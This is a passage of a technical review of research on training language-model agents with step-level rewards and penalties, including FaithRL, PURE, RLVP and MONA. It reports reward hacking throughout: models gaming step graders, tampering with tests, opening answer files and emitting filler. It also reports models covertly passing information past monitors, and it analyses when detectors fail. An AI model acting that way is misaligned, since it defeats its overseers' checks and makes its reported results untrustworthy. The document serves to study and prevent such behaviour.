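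Their remedy replaces the pass-or-fail reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the written solution. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a list of criteria for each problem, such as a requirement to link each step to the one before. A small grader then learned to score solutions against these criteria. With the rest of the training set-up unchanged, the number of flawed solutions of each kind changed as follows:

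| Flaw in a correctly answered solution | Answer reward | Criteria reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Ignored condition, such as dividing by a possible zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues suggest that harmless errors may have increased because longer derivations leave more room for mistakes. The chance that at least one of 1,024 solutions to an AIME 2024 problem was correct and soundly reasoned rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini both wrote the criteria and judged the solutions in this evaluation. In human checks, its judgments agreed well with those of experts and didn't favour the new method, so a drop as large as 175 to 50 is hard to dismiss.

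This experiment adds a judgement of the steps, but the grader still gives the whole solution one score at the end, so the experiment doesn't test finer credit assignment. Training on that single score was enough to discourage a step that answer-only training rewards.

### Sentences that the source doesn't support

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) scores individual sentences of reasoning. Its models answer questions about a supplied text, and a sentence counts as *faithful* if the text supports it. If the answer is wrong, the paper's method, FaithRL, gives every token −1. If the answer is right, the answer's tokens get +1, and each sentence of reasoning gets +1 if it is faithful and −1 if it isn't, before penalties for repetition.

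When a grader finds an unsupported sentence, FaithRL also has the model write a new continuation from the text before it. Training then compares the two attempts, which are identical up to that sentence, much as replay compares two branches from a restored state.

Unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% of the reasoning behind correct answers for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 8.3% to 5.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Both comparisons are with the model before training, not with one trained by GRPO. For GRPO, Nie and colleagues plot the share of attempts whose reasoning contains no unsupported sentences. This share fell during GRPO training of the smaller model, even as its final answers became more faithful.

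They attribute the fall to GRPO rewarding unsupported sentences whenever the answer is right. That explanation is incomplete, because the effect cancels on average for sentences that neither help nor hurt the answer. The unsupported sentences may have helped, for instance by recalling facts that the text left out. The fall may also come from longer attempts, which have more chances to include an unsupported sentence. If 2% of sentences are unsupported, 82% of ten-sentence attempts are free of them, but only 20% of eighty-sentence attempts are. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO produced about eight times as many tokens as FaithRL.

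The sentence scores don't account for all of FaithRL's success either. Without the restarts, the smaller model's final answers were faithful to the text 67.2% of the time, compared with 79.8% for the full method and 77.3% for plain GRPO. On this evidence, scoring sentences without restarting attempts made answers more accurate than plain GRPO did but less faithful, although the scores were meant to improve faithfulness.

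### How step scores enter the update

A *process reward model* is a trained model that scores intermediate steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built one from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and used it for training:

1. They replaced the model's last layer with one that outputs a score for each step.
2. They trained the new layer, and then the whole model, to predict the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected.
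3. During reinforcement learning, the grader scored every step of a new solution, and the score became a reward on the step's last token.
4. Each token's *return* was the total of the rewards from that token onward. Subtracting a baseline from other solutions to the same problem gave the advantage.

The meaning of the scores depends on the labels. Human labels like these describe whether a step is correct. Other developers label a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. This method saves human work, but it only spreads the terminal reward over the steps.

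Adding up the scores in the last stage causes trouble. Suppose a solution has three steps of planning, a wrong calculation and a wrong conclusion. Cheng and colleagues propose giving every step up to the worst one the worst score, and later steps zero:

| Step | Score | Return with sum | Return with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | +0.7 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Plan 2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Plan 3 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
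| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Wrong conclusion | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Before the baseline is applied, summing step scores rewards the first two planning steps even though the solution fails. Summing also rewards padding. A correct solution with three steps scored 0.9 each totals 2.7, while a wrong one with ten easy restatements scored 0.8 each and one mistake scored −0.5 totals 7.5. Taking the minimum step score instead ranks the correct solution higher, at 0.9 against −0.5, and adding steps can't raise a minimum.

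In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the minimum. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and add up the results as before. In the example, the calculation gets 88% of the weight and the conclusion 12%, so the first four steps all have a return of about −0.48.

They call the method PURE and tested it on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks:

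| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | About 30% after 80 updates |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

When the step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates. In a real example from the paper, as in the one above, the update favoured planning steps, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead of the sum prevented this. On one benchmark, training with step scores reached the same accuracy as answer-only training in about 30% as many updates.

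The combined method's 5-point lead over answer-only training is less certain. About 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark of 40 problems, and the score for every trained model except the summed version comes from its best saved checkpoint. With the other two base models, the lead was 3.8 and 2.7 points.

### How models exploit step graders

In *Stop Summation*, every run that relied only on step scores eventually ended in reward hacking, which contradicts the subtitle's claim that the minimum is all a process reward model needs. In the run with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this happened after 270 updates, when the step scores rose and the number of right answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The grader reads a solution from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that no solution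 will follow. Taking the minimum doesn't help when a response has only one step, because that step's score is the minimum.

Another version of the method subtracted a baseline at every step instead of every token. If two solutions each earn 0.9 in total and the baseline is 0.3 per step, the first token gets 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 in a one-step solution and 0.9 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.1 in a ten-step solution. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step, which left the grader with no separate steps to score.

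Checking final answers for some problems reduced these failures but didn't prevent others. In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The step grader's training data had no examples of this kind of repetition.

Nie and colleagues ran into a milder problem, in which the model wrote sentences that were true but added nothing. A grader that checks only whether the text supports a sentence gives a restatement the same +1 as a useful inference. FaithRL therefore subtracts 0.2 for the first close repeat of an earlier sentence, 0.4 for the second and so on, until the reward reaches zero. Removing this penalty lowered the smaller model's answer faithfulness by only 1.9 points and its accuracy by 1.2 points.

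Partial credit can be valuable when an honest solution is very rare. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) built a grader that rewards any of five sub-results on the way to the answer to a single AIME problem. They conclude that if the rewards are correct and dense enough, a model can learn behaviour it almost never showed before. Making the rewards correct is much easier for one known problem than for thousands of new ones. A grader that rewarded an easy sub-result every time it appeared would create another incentive to repeat it.

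These failures have made some developers cautious. Cheng and colleagues report that DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model (2025) classed process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt, and they cite it on the danger that models exploit learned rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic quirks of the grader. A final-answer check ignores bad steps, but adding a learned step grader creates new loopholes because the grader can be wrong about any step it scores.

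### From written reasoning to tool calls

Grading the reasoning reduced miracle steps and ignored conditions, and FaithRL's combination of sentence scores and restarts reduced unsupported sentences. These faults all concern correctness or evidence. None of the experiments tested whether a model stopped doing something useful because it was forbidden. Nie and colleagues say their results don't establish whether the method works for tool use.

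Uesato and colleagues expected answer-only rewards to look better in mathematics than in other settings, because a wrong step in mathematics usually makes the right answer less likely. In other settings, an undesirable action may raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied. The results on miracle steps support this concern.

Labels are also harder to get for tool calls. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single agent action is correct, so graders for agents have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. Such an estimate would favour opening the answer file, because doing so helps the agent reach the right answer. Human labels could do better, but only if the instructions told labellers to consider whether the agent had permission for each action. Lightman and colleagues asked labellers only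 whether a step was correct and reasonable.

Grading errors do more harm in long runs. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of good steps as bad, it will mark down at least one step in about 10% of flawless ten-step solutions and 87% of flawless 200-step runs. Under minimum scoring, one such error can determine the return of every step before it.

Tool calls have an advantage over written reasoning because a program can detect them without judging an explanation. A command that opens a file leaves a record in the environment whatever the model writes about it. Written reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues caution, doesn't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. A model that remembers an answer could learn to write a convincing derivation around it, and Mang and colleagues' criteria would reward that derivation. The drop in miracle steps they report may partly reflect models learning to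 disguise those steps.

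## Training experiments that penalise forbidden actions

In the 200-call repair, opening the answer file raises the pass rate from 40% to 80%, so a reward based only on the final result encourages it. To discourage it, training needs a separate signal that the action wasn't allowed. The simplest such signal is a penalty each time a detector flags a forbidden action.

### How large a penalty has to be

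Suppose training subtracts L from the reward when the detector flags the agent's action at call 90. The detector flags 60% of the commands that open the answer file and, by mistake, 10% of the alternatives. The average rewards are then:

- The agent opens the file: 0.80 − 0.60L.
- The agent does something else: 0.40 − 0.10L.

The difference is 0.40 − 0.50L, and the expected update to the step is p(1 − p) times this difference, where p is the probability of opening the file. The update turns negative once L exceeds 0.8. In general, a penalty reverses the update when

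L × (detection rate − false-alarm rate) > gain in pass rate

A detector that flags honest and forbidden commands equally often can't reverse the update with any penalty. The break-even point doesn't depend on how often the agent opens the file, but it does depend on how well the agent does without it:

| Pass rate with the file | Pass rate without it | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
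| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

A penalty of 1 would therefore discourage the step on ordinary tasks and still leave training to reinforce it on the hardest ones.

A penalty barely above break-even also works slowly. At L = 1, the expected update is −0.009, and it takes about 440 attempts before the average update is as large as its standard error. At L = 2, the expected update is −0.054, and it takes about 40 attempts.

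A very large L also discourages honest work, because false alarms penalise honest agents too. An agent that carries on honestly after call 90 gets 0.40 − 0.10L on average, which is less than 0 once L exceeds 4. Beyond that point it would do better to submit its unfinished program at call 90, which fails and gets 0. With this detector, only penalties between 0.8 and 4 discourage opening the file and still leave honest work worthwhile.

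### One step or the whole attempt

A developer can subtract the penalty from the reward for the whole attempt, which lowers the advantage of every step, or only from the advantage of the flagged command's tokens. The break-even penalty for call 90 is the same either way except for its units. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, about 0.5 here, so a penalty applied after that division has to exceed about 1.6 instead of 0.8.

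The two versions of the penalty affect earlier steps differently. In the replay example, the agent opened the answer file in 10% of continuations after listing a certain folder and in 2% after doing something else. If listing the folder has no other use, it raises the pass rate by 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032. A whole-attempt penalty of 1 lowers the expected reward for listing it by 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.040, so training discourages that step as well. A penalty on the command's own tokens doesn't offset the 0.032 gain, so training keeps encouraging the agent to list the folder until it stops opening the file.

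Penalising the whole attempt makes the training signal noisier. The honest repair at call 150 loses reward whenever call 90 does, and this is corrected only by averaging over many attempts. False alarms make the noise much worse. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of calls, an honest attempt with 200 calls collects about 20 false flags. A flat penalty for "at least one flag" would then hit practically every attempt, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group mean. If each flag instead adds a penalty of 0.8, the total varies from attempt to attempt with a standard deviation of about 3.4, seven times that of the pass/fail reward.

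An honest attempt would lose an average of 16 points to false alarms, for a 40% chance of gaining one point. With a penalty of L = 0.8 per false alarm, honest work would be worthwhile only with fewer than one false alarm per two attempts, or a rate below 0.25% per call. Penalties on single steps can work with a higher rate, because each false alarm affects only the call where it happened.

### Rules that don't affect the result

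*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) is the most direct test of step penalties. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and deals with customer service for its users. The paper addresses cases where an agent resolves a billing dispute but phones outside business hours or skips a bank's identity check.

The method combines the usual reward for the final result with a second channel, in which a program checks each action against fixed rules, using only the action and the state before it. The program penalises the tokens of an action that breaks a rule and credits those of an action that meets an obligation, such as doing a required check. Training normalises the two channels separately before adding them, so that differences in final results don't outweigh the rarer rule signals.

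The argument for the second channel starts from the groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, where GRPO has nothing to compare. Let O be the final result, Φ the score from the rules and β its weight. The variance of the total reward within a group is

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, Var(O) is zero and only the penalties for breaking rules provide a signal. If all eight attempts pass but two open the answer file and lose one point each, those two get a normalised score of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58. If all eight open the file, they all get the same score, so the penalties provide no signal either.

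Variance measures the size of the signal but not its direction. Li and Shi call their rules "outcome-neutral" because breaking them doesn't determine whether the task succeeds, which would make the covariance between rule-breaking and success roughly zero. By the break-even formula, any penalty then works as long as the detector is better than chance. By contrast, agents that open the answer file pass more often, so the penalty first has to cancel that advantage. The paper's introduction argues that this harder case, in which rule-breaking raises apparent success, is often found in real deployments, but the main experiments test the easier, outcome-neutral case.

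In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents had to follow rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained on results alone solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. With the second channel, agents broke no rules in almost every attempt, and their success rate stayed high. This held for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

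A more realistic test used TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a live system, and penalised destructive ones such as deleting a database. The policy was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with five training runs per method:

| | With step penalties | Final result only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 9.7% (standard deviation 6.0) | 12.2% (7.6) |
| Violations per attempt | 0.66 (0.63) | 3.71 (0.52) |
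| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |

The ranges for violations don't overlap between the two methods, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The penalised agent didn't become passive either, since it took about three times as many productive actions as the other agent. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty would lower the success rate of an agent that can do the tasks. Li and Shi name this as the next thing to test.

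They also compared the step signal with a whole-attempt signal on tasks with four stages of file operations. When they combined the same rule scores into one total reward, the agent needed about twice as many attempts to reach the success threshold. This fits the noise argument above, although the comparison measured how fast the agent learned the task, not how often it broke the rules.

The paper's details warrant some caution. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent, Claude Code, planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while the two authors directed and reviewed the work by voice. The chart of the simulated tasks gives three training runs in its title but five in its caption. The TerminalBench difference is large enough that a similar error would not erase it, but such an error might undermine smaller claims in the paper.

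### When a penalty stops the agent from acting

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for the final result as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the permitted action early in training, and that the target is hard to game.

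An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. In one experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model wrote formal mathematical proofs, and its only reward signal was a penalty for each invalid proof step. Its success rate collapsed to about zero in all three training runs. Adding a reward for progress prevented the collapse in only one of three runs, so such a reward doesn't reliably compensate for a badly chosen penalty.

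Training can also collapse when the agent still receives the final reward. In simulated airline customer service, an agent trained with general rules, such as confirming before each risky action, learned to avoid those actions entirely and stopped helping customers. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem. But training with them never beat training on the result alone, because the rules couldn't determine which of several permitted changes the customer wanted.

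The fourth rule comes from a task with a hidden requirement. To write to a protected file, the agent first has to read an access list and request permission. Otherwise, the write reports success but changes nothing. The model never read the access list on its own, so there was never a read to reward, and every method based only on rewards failed. With a single scripted demonstration, training reached perfect success on new examples. For call 90, this means a penalty can work only if the agent already tries an honest alternative from time to time.

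Li and Shi replaced the program that checks the rules with the model's own judgement of its actions, to show the danger of a target the model can game. The model caught every violation and 94% of its flags were correct, yet training on those flags changed nothing. Li and Shi blame the 6% of flags that were wrong. This explanation seems incomplete, because by the break-even formula a detector this accurate should easily discourage a neutral action. The rule-based version was also unreliable. Its success rate averaged 33% over three runs with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce. The mathematics experiments, where models exploited step graders, are better evidence against learned judges.

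### Penalties for tampering with tests

A forbidden action that actually raises the reward is a harder test. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files. One contains the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle, swap in an easier one or make the test accept any answer. Because the puzzle is simple arithmetic, the researchers can always tell whether a passing answer is correct.

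The models first learned to imitate 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions passed by cheating. Reinforcement learning then amplified this behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles.

The penalty applies to the whole attempt. An honest pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a pass achieved by tampering with the tests earns 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. Honest success recovered and kept improving. Explicit instructions not to touch the tests stopped the cheating faster but damaged honest performance, which fell to zero with the stricter wording.

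The smallest penalty, 0.25, works even though cheating still earns 0.75. Honest attempts earn more reward on average if the model solves more than 75% of puzzles under this penalty, or more than 25% under the largest. In the best condition, the model solved about 78%, so even the smallest penalty could be enough once the model had become good at the puzzle.

By the same arithmetic, the penalty can fail to discourage cheating on puzzles that the model can't solve. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight cheats and earns 0.25 while seven honest attempts fail and earn 0. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which the penalty also makes four times smaller, so the cheating attempt still gets +2.65, the same as without a penalty. Cheating scores worse than failing only if the penalty is above 1.

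Khalifa and colleagues got their best result without any penalty, by removing the cheating solutions from the imitation data and then running the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, since training can't reinforce an action that the model never tries. The data has to be checked only once, whereas a penalty requires a detector throughout training. But clean data won't protect every model, because two of the eight they tested learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, with no examples to imitate.

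*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) looks for signs of cheating inside the model. The models write programs for LeetCode problems and can overwrite the test function. A program that runs earns a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests adds 3. The models first rewrote the tests in ways that their own programs still failed, then returned to honest attempts for about 15 updates, and finally went back to tampering, this time with tests that always passed. When the researchers limited how many correct attempts could count in each update, the models returned to tampering sooner. Cheating becomes relatively more attractive when honest work is rewarded less often, as in the break-even table.

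Their remedy, *Advantage Modification*, has four stages:

1. They write 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, in which one sentence takes a shortcut and the other doesn't.
2. Over 60 of the pairs, the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. The other 20 pairs serve to check it.
3. Each attempt gets a score z for how far its activations lie in that direction, relative to the other attempts in its group.
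4. If z is above zero, training multiplies the attempt's reward by 1 − α × sigmoid(z) before computing the advantages. The sigmoid function rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1.

The signal therefore falls on the whole attempt, although it comes from inside the model and not from a check of the files. The table shows how often the trained models rewrote the tests when they could, and how many problems they solved when they couldn't:

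| Training | Phi-4-mini: tampering | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: tampering | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests protected from the start | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

At the setting Wu and Tang chose, α = 2, the change they call a discount can make a reward negative. An attempt with z = 1 that earns 3.5 by cheating ends up with −1.6. At α = 1 it would keep 0.9, still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that runs and fails. Phi-4-mini's tampering rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, so the penalty became effective roughly where cheating stopped earning more than an honest failure. The advantage over an ordinary judge is fairly small, and the published rates have no error margins. Protecting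 the tests worked better than any penalty and, as the researchers acknowledge, is also simpler. They gave the models access to the tests to study the cheating.

Both studies use single responses in which the forbidden edit makes up much of the text, so penalising the whole response loses little precision. In a 200-call run with one forbidden call, the same penalty would also fall on the other 199 calls.

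### Penalties for filler in long software tasks

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services and the University of Illinois, applies step penalties to full software tasks. Each attempt gets +1 or −1 for its final result. The method also divides the attempt into stages, such as reproducing the fault and checking the repair, and scores each stage, partly with a language model as judge. This gives the agent an incentive to look busy, and it might run the same test several times so that it seems to be making repeated attempts at a repair.

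A third score can only lower the reward. Fixed rules flag any single step that matches one of six patterns, including the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing and scripts that only print fixed text. A flagged step gets a reward of −1 or lower, even if the attempt passes. If the attempt passes and the stage also succeeds, the neighbouring steps get +1.5. The method then normalises rewards over all steps in the same stage, so a flagged step can score below its neighbours even if every attempt in the group contains a flagged step.

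After 30 updates, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the penalties solved 56.0% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 49.4% without them. Without the penalties, repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the level of the untrained model, while the full method almost eliminated them. The penalty had to overcome a reward for filler, because the judge gave higher scores to stages that contained it. This case is therefore closer to the problem at call 90 than the neutral rules in *RLVP* are, although filler is wasteful rather than forbidden.

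Even if Wang and colleagues added a rule against opening answer files, their method would still not penalise call 90. To limit exploitation of the stage scores, they use stage and step scores only in groups where no attempt passes or at least 75% do. When three of eight attempts pass, each step is scored only on the result of its attempt. The penalty would apply only after the pass rate had risen to 75%, and by then the model might be opening the file routinely.

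### Detectors with patterned errors

The main objection to all these penalties is that a model may learn to evade detection instead of avoiding the forbidden act. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) observed this with a 4-billion-parameter model in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Their experiments also suggest that detectors hold up better when their errors are random, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. They compared realistic detectors with simulated ones that gave the correct verdict except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. Simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat realistic ones of similar or higher accuracy, both in suppressing cheating and in preserving honest performance.

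Random errors don't make a weak detector strong enough, however. In the coding task, a successful cheat earned 3.5 and an honest attempt about 1.55 on average, since roughly 35% of honest attempts succeeded. With a penalty of 3 on the whole response, the average rewards are:

| Detector accuracy | Cheating | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 | 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 |
| 70% | 3.5 − 0.7 × 3 = 1.4 | 1.55 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.65 |

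Wong and colleagues give the figures for 90% accuracy, where honesty yields more reward than cheating, but at 70% cheating yields more. The break-even formula gives the same result. Cheating gains 1.95, so for honesty to yield more, the detection rate has to exceed the false-alarm rate by more than 65 percentage points. The difference is 80 points at 90% accuracy and 40 points at 70%.

Two of the paper's other findings also fit the formula. Small penalties did not reduce cheating, and neither did detectors that rarely flagged anything. Easier problems reduced it even without a detector. Every unmonitored training run ended in cheating on the hard set, where the untrained model solved 20% of problems, compared with six in ten runs on an easier set, where it solved 49%.

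Developers can't use the simulated detector in practice, because it needs the true answer for every response. A thorough review of randomly chosen attempts would approximate it, since the violations it missed would depend on which attempts were selected, not on what the agent did. If reviewers examined 60% of attempts and made no mistakes, a penalty above 0.67 would reverse the update at call 90. If they examined only 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 8, which is tolerable only if false alarms are extremely rare.

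Fixed rules, by contrast, are almost never wrong about the actions they describe, which is why they worked so well against destructive commands and filler. But they miss every forbidden action that nobody thought to list, and they can't detect harm that arises only when permitted steps are combined.

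## Experiments that stop later reward from reaching earlier steps

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program, and its final score is the share of those tests that the program passes. The agent can score well by writing correct but very easy tests and a program that does little more than pass them. A rule that checks each test for correctness would not detect this.

Scoring every step doesn't solve this problem by itself, because ordinary training adds later rewards to the credit for earlier steps. Suppose a rater slightly prefers thorough tests:

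| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If the agent writes easy tests 10% of the time, the expected update to that choice is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.7 − 1.3) = +0.036, so ordinary training reinforces the easy tests even though the rater scored them lower. The rater would have to score them at least 0.5 below the thorough tests to reverse the update.

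If only the score for the tests counted towards the choice of tests, the update would be 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.009, and the agent would learn to write thorough tests. The later score would still train the agent to write a program that passes.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In a state s, ordinary training looks for the action a that maximises

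r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA looks for the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model. To train a language model this way, the researchers cut each attempt into separate one-step attempts, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and run the usual policy-gradient update.

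MONA combines a process reward, given as approval of each action, with a shorter horizon. The approval may draw on the agent's explanation of its action or on weeks of research by experts, but it must not use what actually happened after the action, because later reward would then reach the earlier step through the approval.

Under MONA, the final pass in the 200-call repair would count only towards the submission after call 200, and the update for each earlier call would depend on the overseer's approval of that call. Suppose the overseer gives 0.3 to the command that opens the answer file at call 90 and 0.5 to a search of the code. The expected update for opening the file is then 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.018, even though opening it doubles the pass rate. To discourage the command, a penalty under ordinary training has to outweigh that gain, whereas under MONA the command only needs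 a lower average score than the search. But the overseer might score the command higher than the search if they think reading the expected output is a sensible way to find the fault, and MONA would then reinforce it.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues define *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Writing easy tests and a trivial program that passes them fits this definition, because the trivial program would fail thorough tests and the easy tests earn little without a passing program. Opening the answer file and pasting its contents into the program also fits. *Single-step reward hacking* needs only one undesired action, such as flattering a user to get a good rating.

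The theorem in the MONA paper uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the state right after the action, the immediate reward and the approval.

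MONA removes the incentive to prepare for a later exploit, but it leaves an incentive to impress the overseer, because an action can still earn approval by looking more useful than it is.

The theorem also concerns incentives, not what a trained model will do. A model may have learned a habit elsewhere, or the set-up for a hack may happen to look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues found no general guarantee that a shorter horizon is safer or that a longer one earns more. In one of their counterexamples, the agent chooses between two paths:

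| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | +91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts one step or all three picks the upper path. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with +9 and picks the worse path.

### Two-step experiments with a language model

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a task like the one with easy tests. Each attempt had two steps. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The researchers used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, and ran each with ten random seeds.

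Ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the agent's own tests but much worse programs, as measured by separate tests that the agent never saw. After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the agent often repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. MONA agents also tried the easy-test strategy during training, but the updates didn't reinforce it.

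The weights in this experiment favored the hack under ordinary training. The rating of the tests counted only a tenth as much as the program's score, so the best tests could earn at most 0.1 more than the worst. Easy tests therefore increased the total reward if they raised the program's score by more than 0.1. Under MONA, the weight doesn't change which tests score higher, so even a small difference in the rating is enough to favor better tests.

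In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, said the rater probably also favoured fuller tests, although its instructions asked only about correctness. If it had scored easy and thorough tests equally, the update under MONA would have been zero, and the result would have depended on what the model already tended to write. The team didn't run that version. Lindner considers the biased rater a reasonable stand-in for a person who senses that ten identical tests are odd without recognising the plan behind them.

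The starting point was also artificial, because Gemini could already solve such problems and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack and MONA still avoided it, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MONA prevents this hack than that it teaches useful skills.

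In the other language-model task, which also had two steps, the agent summarised a loan application and then made a decision using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned a personal characteristic the agent wasn't supposed to use, but the artificial data made that characteristic useful for predicting the rewarded decision. Over five seeds, agents from ordinary training learned to pass the information on in ways the monitor missed. When the researchers changed only the characteristic in an application, these agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored about as well as an agent can without the information, and the same change didn't affect their scores.

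In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded open mentions of the characteristic, but the agent still passed the information on covertly. This weakens the loan result as evidence about monitors. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention the characteristic openly even before training. The reward for the later decision seems to have taught the agent to pass on the information, while the monitor had little influence on how it did so.

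Multi-step hacks were also hard to produce. In another task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several forms of coordination but never settled on one, so the team couldn't test whether MONA prevents such coordination.

### Longer horizons and noisy approval

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer attempts in a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid and can push two boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and an attempt lasts at most 50 moves. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the attempt ends when a camera detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and score twice.

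The researchers based the approval on a policy they had trained to push in only one box. They calculated that policy's expected reward after each action. Blocking the camera doesn't help a policy that stops at one box, so that action earned no extra approval.

The agent in the main experiment used value iteration, not a neural network. Value iteration calculates the best action exactly for a chosen horizon, here from 1 to 50 future moves. When it counted only the next move, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from the positions where the second box brought reward soonest. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the hack appeared only at longer horizons.

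The researchers then added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. With more noise, the agent had to count more future moves to complete the task, but the hack still began at about the same horizon, so the safe range narrowed but didn't disappear. Lindner told Filan that a range of roughly 5 to 15 moves worked, and that the noise did less harm than he had expected.

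Random noise is a mild error, though, as it was for Wong and colleagues' simulated detectors. An overseer who consistently overrates the steps that set up a hack would reinforce them every time, and averaging over more attempts wouldn't correct this. Lindner considers it an open question whether real overseers have such biases.

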